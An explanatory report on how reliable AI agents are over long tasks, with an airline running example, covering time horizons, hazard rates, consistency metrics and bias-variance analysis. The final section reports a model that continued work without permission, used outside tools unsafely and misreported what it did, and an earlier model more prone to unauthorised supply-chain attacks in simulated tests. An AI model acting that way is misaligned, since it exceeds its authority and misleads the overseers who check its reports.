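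Adding and hashing don't need a language model, and an airline would give its agent a calculator for arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their test is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks, and that many real steps are too vague to hand over to a program.

### Ten models on 396 tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how far success falls on more realistic work. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by their estimate of how long a person would need. Ten open models attempted each task three times under each of two harnesses, giving 23,392 completed runs. The table gives the results with the simpler harness. The last three columns are partial scores, where 1 means the agent completed every part of the task.

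| Time a person needs | Success rate | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Software scores fell by half, while document scores hardly changed. Khanal and colleagues explain that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. Reading takes people a long time but is a single step for an agent. The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong, at least across different kinds of work.

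The models' ranking also changed as tasks got longer. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored 75.8 and 74.7 per cent on the shortest tasks, but 34.3 and 54.5 per cent on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place to fourth. It and three other models were within two points of each other on short tasks, but its drop from 94.9 to 66.7 per cent was much larger than the other three's. An airline that chose an agent by its results on simple bookings could easily pick the wrong one for complicated trips.

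In most of Khanal and colleagues' results, success falls more slowly than a constant error rate would predict, though they say it falls faster. They treat a task of 30 minutes to 2 hours as equivalent to four short ones, so a model's predicted success rate is its short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better than this. DeepSeek V3 scored 85 per cent against a predicted 74, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 63 against a predicted 30. The average success rate also stopped falling once tasks were longer than two hours.

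Some of the drop in success may come from the harness rather than the models. The harness limited each run to 120,000 tokens of input and 70 steps, and stopped an agent that kept repeating the same call. Agents are more likely to hit these limits on longer tasks, some of which they might have finished with a larger budget.

### Where failed runs go wrong

Longer tasks also tend to differ from shorter ones in other ways, which makes the effect of length hard to isolate. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by adding subtasks to existing tasks. They tested GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Success rates held up at first and then dropped sharply, almost immediately on websites and later on operating systems and databases.

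They give the example of a robot that reliably moves one coloured cube but fails completely once the task needs three steps in sequence. If each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time independently, all three would succeed 73 per cent of the time, so small, constant errors can't explain the complete failure. Either the added steps are harder, or doing them in sequence makes each one harder.

A language model sorted the failures into types, and on a sample of 40 its labels agreed closely with a human's. Bad planning was a large category, and agents also lost track of instructions that were still in the context. In one example, a user tells the agent never to touch the payments tables, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index from them. The running sum shows that execution can fail even when the plan is given, but when agents have to make their own plans, many failures start there.

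*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs back to their first harmful error. The median error occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, but the visible effects usually came much later. In 72 per cent of the runs, the agent's records contained evidence against the mistake before the final failure, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the error came from a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again.

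In one case from the paper, an agent failed without making any dramatic mistake. It had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, but it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice a mistake and recover. The errors also appear early partly because the researchers measured their position relative to the run's length. An agent that waits for 81 turns makes the run longer, and so its original error counts as earlier. Claude annotated the runs, and in 37 of the 88 that could be compared with human labels of the decisive mistake, it placed the origin earlier than the human label did.

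*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tested 15 leading models on 77 long command-line tasks, also attributes much of the difficulty to preserving progress and turning partial solutions into finished ones. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Backlund and Petersson, the agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. The individual decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that every model in the original test had runs that went off course after the model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. If the agent wrongly believes a delivery has arrived, its later decisions will be based on that mistake, even if they are otherwise sensible.

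Khanal and colleagues tried to detect such breakdowns automatically and reported "meltdowns" in 19 per cent of DeepSeek V3's longest runs and 13 per cent of MiniMax M2.5's, although these were two of the best models. But their detector responds to a varied mix of tools within a few steps, so it could flag an agent that is working through a difficult problem and would miss one that repeats the same useless call.

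### Horizons measured in human time

The research organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that agents can complete. It records how long skilled people take on each task, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 50 per cent. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the agent takes.

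METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives these horizons:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |

A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR's original 2025 study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimates that METR's 80 per cent horizon doubles every 4.2 months, so the tasks that agents complete fairly reliably have also been getting longer.

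METR's test has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find out whether the trend has continued, it would need many more tasks that take people days to complete.

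An airline can't use an agent that fails half the time, so it needs to know how long a task can be before the agent's success rate falls below 99 per cent. METR's tasks don't provide a precise direct measurement of this length, because measuring such rare failures would take hundreds of runs on very short tasks. The estimate therefore depends on the shape of the curve between the measured points.

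### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested a simple model in which an agent's chance of failing in each minute of human work, its hazard rate, is constant. This is the length formula with minutes in place of steps. The 50 per cent horizon is then a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. In Forethought's version of the essay, Ord points out that, under this model, an agent halfway through a task is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was at the start.

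The half-life fixes every other horizon. For a success rate of 80 per cent,

80% horizon = 50% horizon × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 × 50% horizon

With a constant hazard, the 50 per cent horizon should therefore be about 3.1 times the 80 per cent horizon. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes for the 50 per cent horizon and 27 minutes for the 80 per cent horizon, a ratio of 10.7. A constant hazard would have made the 80 per cent horizon 93 minutes, so the agent failed on short tasks much more often than its success on long ones would suggest.

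Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he discusses an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve,

P(success) = exp(−(t / λ)ᵏ)

where t is the task's length in human time and λ sets the overall scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the curve has a hazard that falls over time. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6, and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the two curves imply:

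| Success rate | Horizon, constant hazard | Horizon, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 hours | 36 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |

The second curve is better for anyone who can check the agent's work and discard failures, because it predicts more successes on very long tasks, but it is worse for the airline. Ord adds that k has hardly changed as models have improved, so the 99 per cent horizon grows at the same rate as the 50 per cent horizon but remains a tiny fraction of it. With k at 0.6, an agent would need a 50 per cent horizon of about 1,160 hours, or 29 working weeks, before it could complete one-hour tasks 99 per cent of the time.

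That calculation extends the curve far beyond the data. Ord notes that the log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is also imprecise. A k of 0.6 would give 6.6 rather than 10.7, and Ord is puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of k for this model was similar to the others. He suspects there is too little data for any single model. METR's revised test also raised the model's 50 per cent horizon to 320 minutes.

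### When some tasks are harder than others

A falling hazard seems to mean that an agent becomes safer as it works, perhaps because it has already dealt with the hard part. But the same curve can appear when no task gets safer at all. Suppose that 40 per cent of an airline's tasks, at every length, involve refunds, which the agent handles badly, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The other 60 per cent have a half-life of 18 hours. With t in minutes, the overall success rate is

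0.4 × (½)^(t/30) + 0.6 × (½)^(t/1080)

The success rate falls to 80 per cent at about 28 minutes and to 50 per cent at about 4 hours 46 minutes, a ratio of about 10, even though the hazard is constant within every task. The refunds cause most of the failures on short tasks, while nearly all the successes on tasks of several hours come from the other kind of task. Differences between tasks could therefore be enough to produce a ratio like that of Opus 4.5.

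Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If an agent's 50 per cent horizon is at least four times its 80 per cent horizon, METR's type of curve could come entirely from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or even from tasks in which the hazard rises. No amount of data on single runs can distinguish these cases.

Running each task twice can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, an agent that does the same one-hour task twice faces the same total risk as one that does a two-hour task once. The chance that both one-hour runs succeed should therefore equal the chance that a single two-hour run succeeds, even if tasks differ in difficulty. If the hazard falls during a task, two one-hour runs are riskier than one two-hour run, so a single run with the same chance of success would be longer than two hours.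 If the hazard rises, it would be shorter.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For five frontier models on the older set of tasks, the matching length was less than double, which suggests a rising hazard. On the newer set, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times.

The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that carries on. These are strong assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. If human time is only a loose measure of difficulty, an agent could succeed every time on some tasks and never on others, and the test would give the same result as it does for a rising hazard. Zhao says that settling the matter requires experiments on the same task at several lengths. The running sum is one such experiment, and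 its error rate did rise. Success on Wang, Bai and colleagues' extended tasks also fell more sharply than it would with a constant error rate.

The constant-error model most likely fails in two ways that partly offset each other. Errors can become more frequent as a task goes on, while differences in difficulty between tasks raise the average success rate on long ones.

### Size, thinking, rewards and the harness

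METR's trend shows that newer agents can do longer tasks, but it doesn't show why, because developers changed many things at once between models. Narrower comparisons can separate some of the causes.

The running sum gives the clearest evidence that size helps. Larger models of the same family stayed accurate for longer and handled long contexts better. This isn't quite a test of size alone, because the Qwen3 models were also trained with rewards. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude from the kinds of failure they saw that larger models won't be enough, but they don't compare models of different sizes. In Khanal and colleagues' study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had a success rate of 54.5 per cent on the longest tasks and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model had 55.6 per cent, so training matters as well as size.

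Thinking had a larger effect than size in the single-turn test. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could add fewer than four numbers, while DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100. That comparison combines the effects of reward training and written reasoning, which the experiments on smaller models partly separate. Qwen3 models had reward training but still needed thinking turned on to keep adding even two numbers per turn. Gemma 3 models could also do this when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Written reasoning is therefore necessary for these tasks, and a prompt can provide some of its benefit. Reward training seems to make the reasoning more effective, but no comparison here held everything else constant.

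Extra computation helped mainly when the model used it to reason step by step. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B as many tokens for parallel answers as it would have used for step-by-step reasoning, then took a majority vote. The model did much worse this way than when it reasoned step by step. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped Gemma models at first but filled their context windows sooner, and Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes in the checking.

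Even the newest models still do worse on longer chains of events, but how much worse depends partly on the harness, the software around the model. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for simulated 3D worlds in which one event must physically cause the next. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by about four-fifths between short chains and chains of 13 steps. The same model's score fell much less inside OpenAI's Codex harness, and Claude Fable 5.1's score also declined more gradually inside Anthropic's Claude Code.

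Khanal and colleagues' second harness let the agent save notes, which then appeared in every later prompt. No model did better with it on tasks longer than 30 minutes, and Kimi K2.5's partial score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The notes used up steps and tokens that the agent needed for the task. Harnesses can also cause failures that look like the model's. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one system. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the main agent, and the harness then submitted an answer that no agent had written.

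*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists how to divide credit between model and harness as one of the field's main open measurement problems. Developers can still test harness changes one at a time, as Sinha and colleagues did when they removed all but the most recent turns from Gemma 3 12B's context. The model then kept an accurate total for longer, because its context contained fewer of its old mistakes. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total from its earlier work. If an airline did the same with its agent, it would remove the agent's earlier errors from the context, but it might also remove the passenger's request not to fly overnight.

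## Whether agents behave the same way from run to run

After an airline tests its agent on one rebooking, the agent may still take different steps or reach a different outcome when another passenger sends the same request about the same fare. Next-token prediction can lead to either varied or consistent behavior, depending on the model's training data and the information in its context.

### Copying clerks who disagree

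Suppose a passenger moves to a cheaper flight. In the log, clerks refund the difference to the passenger's card in 70 per cent of such cases and issue a voucher in the other 30 per cent. A model with the lowest possible log loss gives these actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If it picks at those rates in ten separate sessions, the chance that all ten choices agree is

0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰ = 0.028

or about 3 per cent. Even two sessions agree only 58 per cent of the time. The model's predictions are perfect, but passengers with identical cases get different treatment.

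Each clerk may have been consistent, with 70 per cent always giving refunds and 30 per cent always giving vouchers. If the agent handles ten such passengers in one session and its earlier choices stay in the context, a good predictor makes the same choice every time, because after one refund the only plausible clerk is one who always gives refunds. If only half of the clerks have a fixed habit and the rest choose afresh each time, giving refunds 70 per cent of the time, then after three refunds in a row the predictor gives a fourth a probability of 0.90.

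Learning to predict the next token can therefore make a model consistent within a session. But each new session starts with an empty history, so the model again has no earlier decisions to show which kind of clerk it is continuing. The airline can make behavior more consistent across sessions by stating its refund rule in every prompt, provided the model has learned to follow such rules.

### Temperature and rewards

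Developers can change how the harness picks from the model's probabilities, usually by setting the temperature, T. The harness raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If each action in the refund example is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of a refund from 0.7 to 0.84, and all ten sessions then agree 19 per cent of the time. At a temperature of zero, the harness always takes the most likely token.

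Even then, two runs can differ. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the result of a computer's arithmetic depends slightly on the order of operations, which can change with server load. These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied, but one changed token alters the context for everything after it. Users also can't set the temperature of the reasoning models the researchers tested.

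Lowering the temperature doesn't make the most likely action correct. If the fare rules require a voucher, an agent at temperature zero gets every case wrong, while the sampling agent gets 30 per cent right.

Reinforcement learning can make an agent more consistent if the reward favours one action. With a reward of 1 for a refund, 0 for a voucher and the penalty strength of 0.25 used earlier, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective gives refunds 99.2 per cent of the time. The chance that ten sessions all end in the same action is then 92 per cent. But if the scoring program accepts either action, the best policy keeps the original 70:30 split. Rewarding correct outcomes therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent's methods uniform.

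### What the average hides

An agent that always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks has the same pass@1 as one that has a 60 per cent chance of solving each task. But pass^8, the share of tasks solved in all eight of eight runs, is 60 per cent for the first agent and 0.6⁸, or 1.7 per cent, for the second.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Khanal and colleagues cite a result from the retail part of τ-bench, where GPT-4o succeeded in 61 per cent of single runs but solved only 25 per cent of tasks in all eight runs. If it had had the same 61 per cent chance on every task, it would have solved 1.9 per cent of them in all eight. An agent that always solved a quarter of the tasks and solved each of the others 48 per cent of the time would produce both observed figures.

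In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) found a similar mixture in the public records of Toolathlon, a test in which agents use real software such as calendars, email and online shops. Each of 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times. The table covers the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs.

| Successful runs out of three | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 286 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 248 | 10.8% |
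| 1 | 267 | 11.7% |
| 0 | 1,485 | 65.0% |

Most failures here were consistent. But in 64 per cent of the cases where a model solved a task at least once, it also failed that task at least once. Three runs can't establish that an agent always succeeds, since an agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each run succeeds in all three 73 per cent of the time.

### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured whether newer models behave more dependably. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.)

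Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. They also asked each agent how confident it was, and had another model check the records for broken rules. They calculated twelve metrics from the results.

Their formula for outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

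(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at ¼, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by ¼ and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². An agent scores 1 on a task if its five runs all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The score also determines how often two runs agree, which is (1 + score) / 2. With p = 0.7 the score is 0.16, and two runs agree 58 per cent of the time, as in the refund example.

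The results varied by dimension:

| Dimension | Stronger results | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Agents used a similar mix of actions each time | Outcomes, the order of actions and costs varied between runs |
| Robustness | Most agents coped with failing tools and changed formats | Rewording the task made some agents less accurate, especially on GAIA |
| Predictability | Recent models' average confidence was closer to their success rate | On GAIA, recent models were no better at telling which tasks they had failed |
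| Safety | Recent models broke fewer rules | Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench |

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but the overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks are easier to do consistently because the agent has a limited set of tools, whereas an agent searching the web can go wrong in many more ways.

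Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy. They were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench or more predictable on GAIA. Larger models did better on calibration (the match between confidence and success), robustness and safety, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task and so varying more between runs. The result complicates the expectation that scale will make agents reliable, though part of it may come from the formula.

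### How far the result depends on the metrics

The consistency formula gives the same score for always failing as for always succeeding. For an agent with the same chance of success on every task, it gives:

| Chance of success | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% |

An agent whose success rate rises from 10 to 50 per cent therefore appears to become less consistent, even though an airline would prefer the improved agent. A small model could score well on consistency by failing the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues say this probably explains why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions.

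The overall score also depends on the weights. Getting the same outcome each time counts for only one ninth of the score, the same as taking similar actions or keeping costs steady. An agent that always makes the right booking but sometimes checks prices before looking up the reservation loses points. An auditor may care about the order, but a passenger won't. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied methods can be useful and suggest leaving out the action-similarity metric in those cases.

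Two other choices make progress look slower. Most models already had near-perfect scores for coping with failing tools and changed formats, so two ninths of the overall score could hardly rise. The overall score also leaves out safety, where recent models had clearly improved.

The airline results rest on only 26 tasks. If an agent succeeds in three of five runs on one task instead of all five, its average consistency drops by 0.04. Using only five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average. Setting the temperature to zero probably inflates consistency further, as the researchers acknowledge. They also used only one harness for each test.

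Faulty tasks don't seem to explain the low consistency. Agents were not reliably more consistent on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set of 50. Their confidence did match their results much better on the sound tasks, because the grading on the faulty ones had counted some correct answers as wrong.

The claim that reliability has barely improved is therefore much weaker than the finding that agents still get different outcomes on the same task. By a different measure, METR's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task that agents complete fairly reliably is growing rapidly. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, the airline may know which tasks to keep away from one agent but not from another that is equally accurate.

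### Drifting off the usual path

Lee used the Toolathlon records to look for differences between a model's successful and failed runs on the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. The measure of how closely a run followed this usual path is the Jaccard similarity,

number of tools in both the run and the list / number of tools in either

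For a rebooking, the list might contain the reservation lookup, the flight search and the booking update. A run that used all three plus the cancellation tool would score 3/4, and one that skipped the flight search would score 2/3.

Across 488 combinations of model and task where some runs succeeded and others failed, successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). The effect is small. On a fitted curve, a rise of 0.060 corresponds to a success rate about 5 percentage points higher, and in about 40 per cent of the combinations the successful runs followed the path no more closely than the failed ones.

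Halfway through the runs, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and it became clear only near the end. Departures from the path also came in clusters. After a call to a tool that wasn't on the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list than after a call to a listed tool. Lee concludes that small random departures lead to further ones until the run fails.

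But the causation could run the other way. An agent that misreads a reservation may use the normal tools until its booking fails, then try unusual ones. This would also produce a difference that appears late. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that harmful errors typically occurred early in failed runs and had visible effects much later, which fits this explanation. Lee's measure records only the names of tools, so it would miss many such errors, such as a search for the wrong date.

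Lee argues that the comparison reveals a cause because the model and task are the same and only random sampling differs. This rules out differences in the model's ability or the task's difficulty, but something else within a run, such as a misread file, could still lead to both unusual tools and failure. Lee acknowledges this and proposes an experiment in which a program copies a run partway through and steers one copy back to the usual tools.

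Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter point would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. Nobody has tested this, and about half of the gain might come from any fresh attempt, since the average success rate in the mixed group was 49 per cent. Restarting also doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as cancelling a ticket.

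Lee writes in the paper's abstract that more capable models alone can't make agents reliable. The data don't show this, because Lee compared runs of the same model and did not test whether larger models have fewer mixed results.

### Variance and bias

If an agent is wrong on average, its errors have a systematic part, called bias. The part that changes from run to run is called variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from each. They usually collected at least 30 answers to every question and calculated

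error = bias² + variance

They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence".

A pass-or-fail task shows how the measure behaves. If success counts as 1, failure as 0, and the agent succeeds with probability p, its average squared error is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Dividing the variance by the total gives p, so variance's share of the error on a single pass-or-fail test equals the success rate. Agents that succeed 90 per cent and 10 per cent of the time therefore have error-incoherences of 0.9 and 0.1, although their variance is the same. Hägele and colleagues used a squared-error measure of this kind for coding tasks and mainly a logarithmic one for multiple-choice questions.

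They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In all three areas, variance made up more of the error on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance made up more of the error in the long attempts, although accuracy was about the same.

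This is fairly good evidence that length and variance are linked, but not that longer reasoning causes the variance. The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one can. If so, the pattern would come from the questions rather than from instability in the models.

In the Qwen3 models, the share of error due to variance fell with model size on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Total error still fell as the models grew, so a rising share may simply mean that bias fell faster than variance.

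The researchers found that pattern in an experiment using next-token prediction alone. They trained transformers of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The models predicted each step as a string of digits, and their prediction loss fell smoothly with size. When the models then took a series of steps using their own outputs, greater size reduced bias much faster than variance. The task is far simpler than a real agent's work, but it directly shows that scaling up prediction can reduce an agent's systematic errors more than its inconsistency.

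In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that "incoherence" is a misleading name. A model with almost no bias and slightly more variance than bias would count as highly incoherent despite making hardly any errors, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent. RobertM also argues that the small models in the bowl experiment were biased because they lacked ability, so the result can't show how often capable models will pursue wrong goals. A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted some of the criticism and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, answered that having a model with so little bias would still be "a much better position to be in".

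The distinction matters to an airline because random and systematic errors need different remedies. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while the bias didn't change. An agent can average several draft decisions this way, but only before it takes an action such as cancelling a ticket.

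### Errors that rerunning can't fix

Suppose two agents each wrongly waive a fee in 20 per cent of sessions. Agent C does so at random, while Agent D does so in exactly the sessions where a passenger mentions a funeral. Running each session only once can't distinguish the two.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong waivers, one decision per session | 20% | 20% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
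| Wrong waivers, majority of three decisions | 10% | 20% |

Agent D gets a perfect consistency score, but voting can't correct its mistakes. Passengers could also exploit the agent once they discovered what to say. Its mistakes are easier to prevent, though, because the airline can send every request that mentions a funeral to a clerk.

A single incident may not show whether a chatbot makes an error every time or only occasionally. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's rules did not allow. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The chatbot might have given the same wrong advice to everyone who asked, or to one customer in a hundred. To find out, the airline would have had to ask it the same question many times and then vary the details.

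The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

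These accounts, which draw on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, give no failure rates and don't report whether repeated runs of the same test had different results. But they suggest more than random variation. Rai reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. It was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes how hard it is to make an agent persist through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. If training made the model more persistent in general, it could have both reduced unfinished work and increased unauthorised work. This explanation is unconfirmed, and OpenAI plans to investigate the cause.

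A stable tendency doesn't have to appear in every run. Mint also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulated tests, the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Suppose, using invented rates, that one model carries out such an attack in 30 per cent of runs and another in 5 per cent. If every run carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one attack in ten runs is 97 per cent for the first model and 40 per cent for the second. The difference between the models would be systematic even though nobody could predict which runs would contain an attack.

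More capable agents may therefore fail at the task less often but exceed their authority more often. A test that checks only the final booking could miss this. The airline can have its harness reject any change the passenger hasn't confirmed, which would block an unauthorised booking whether the agent attempts one at random or on every run.
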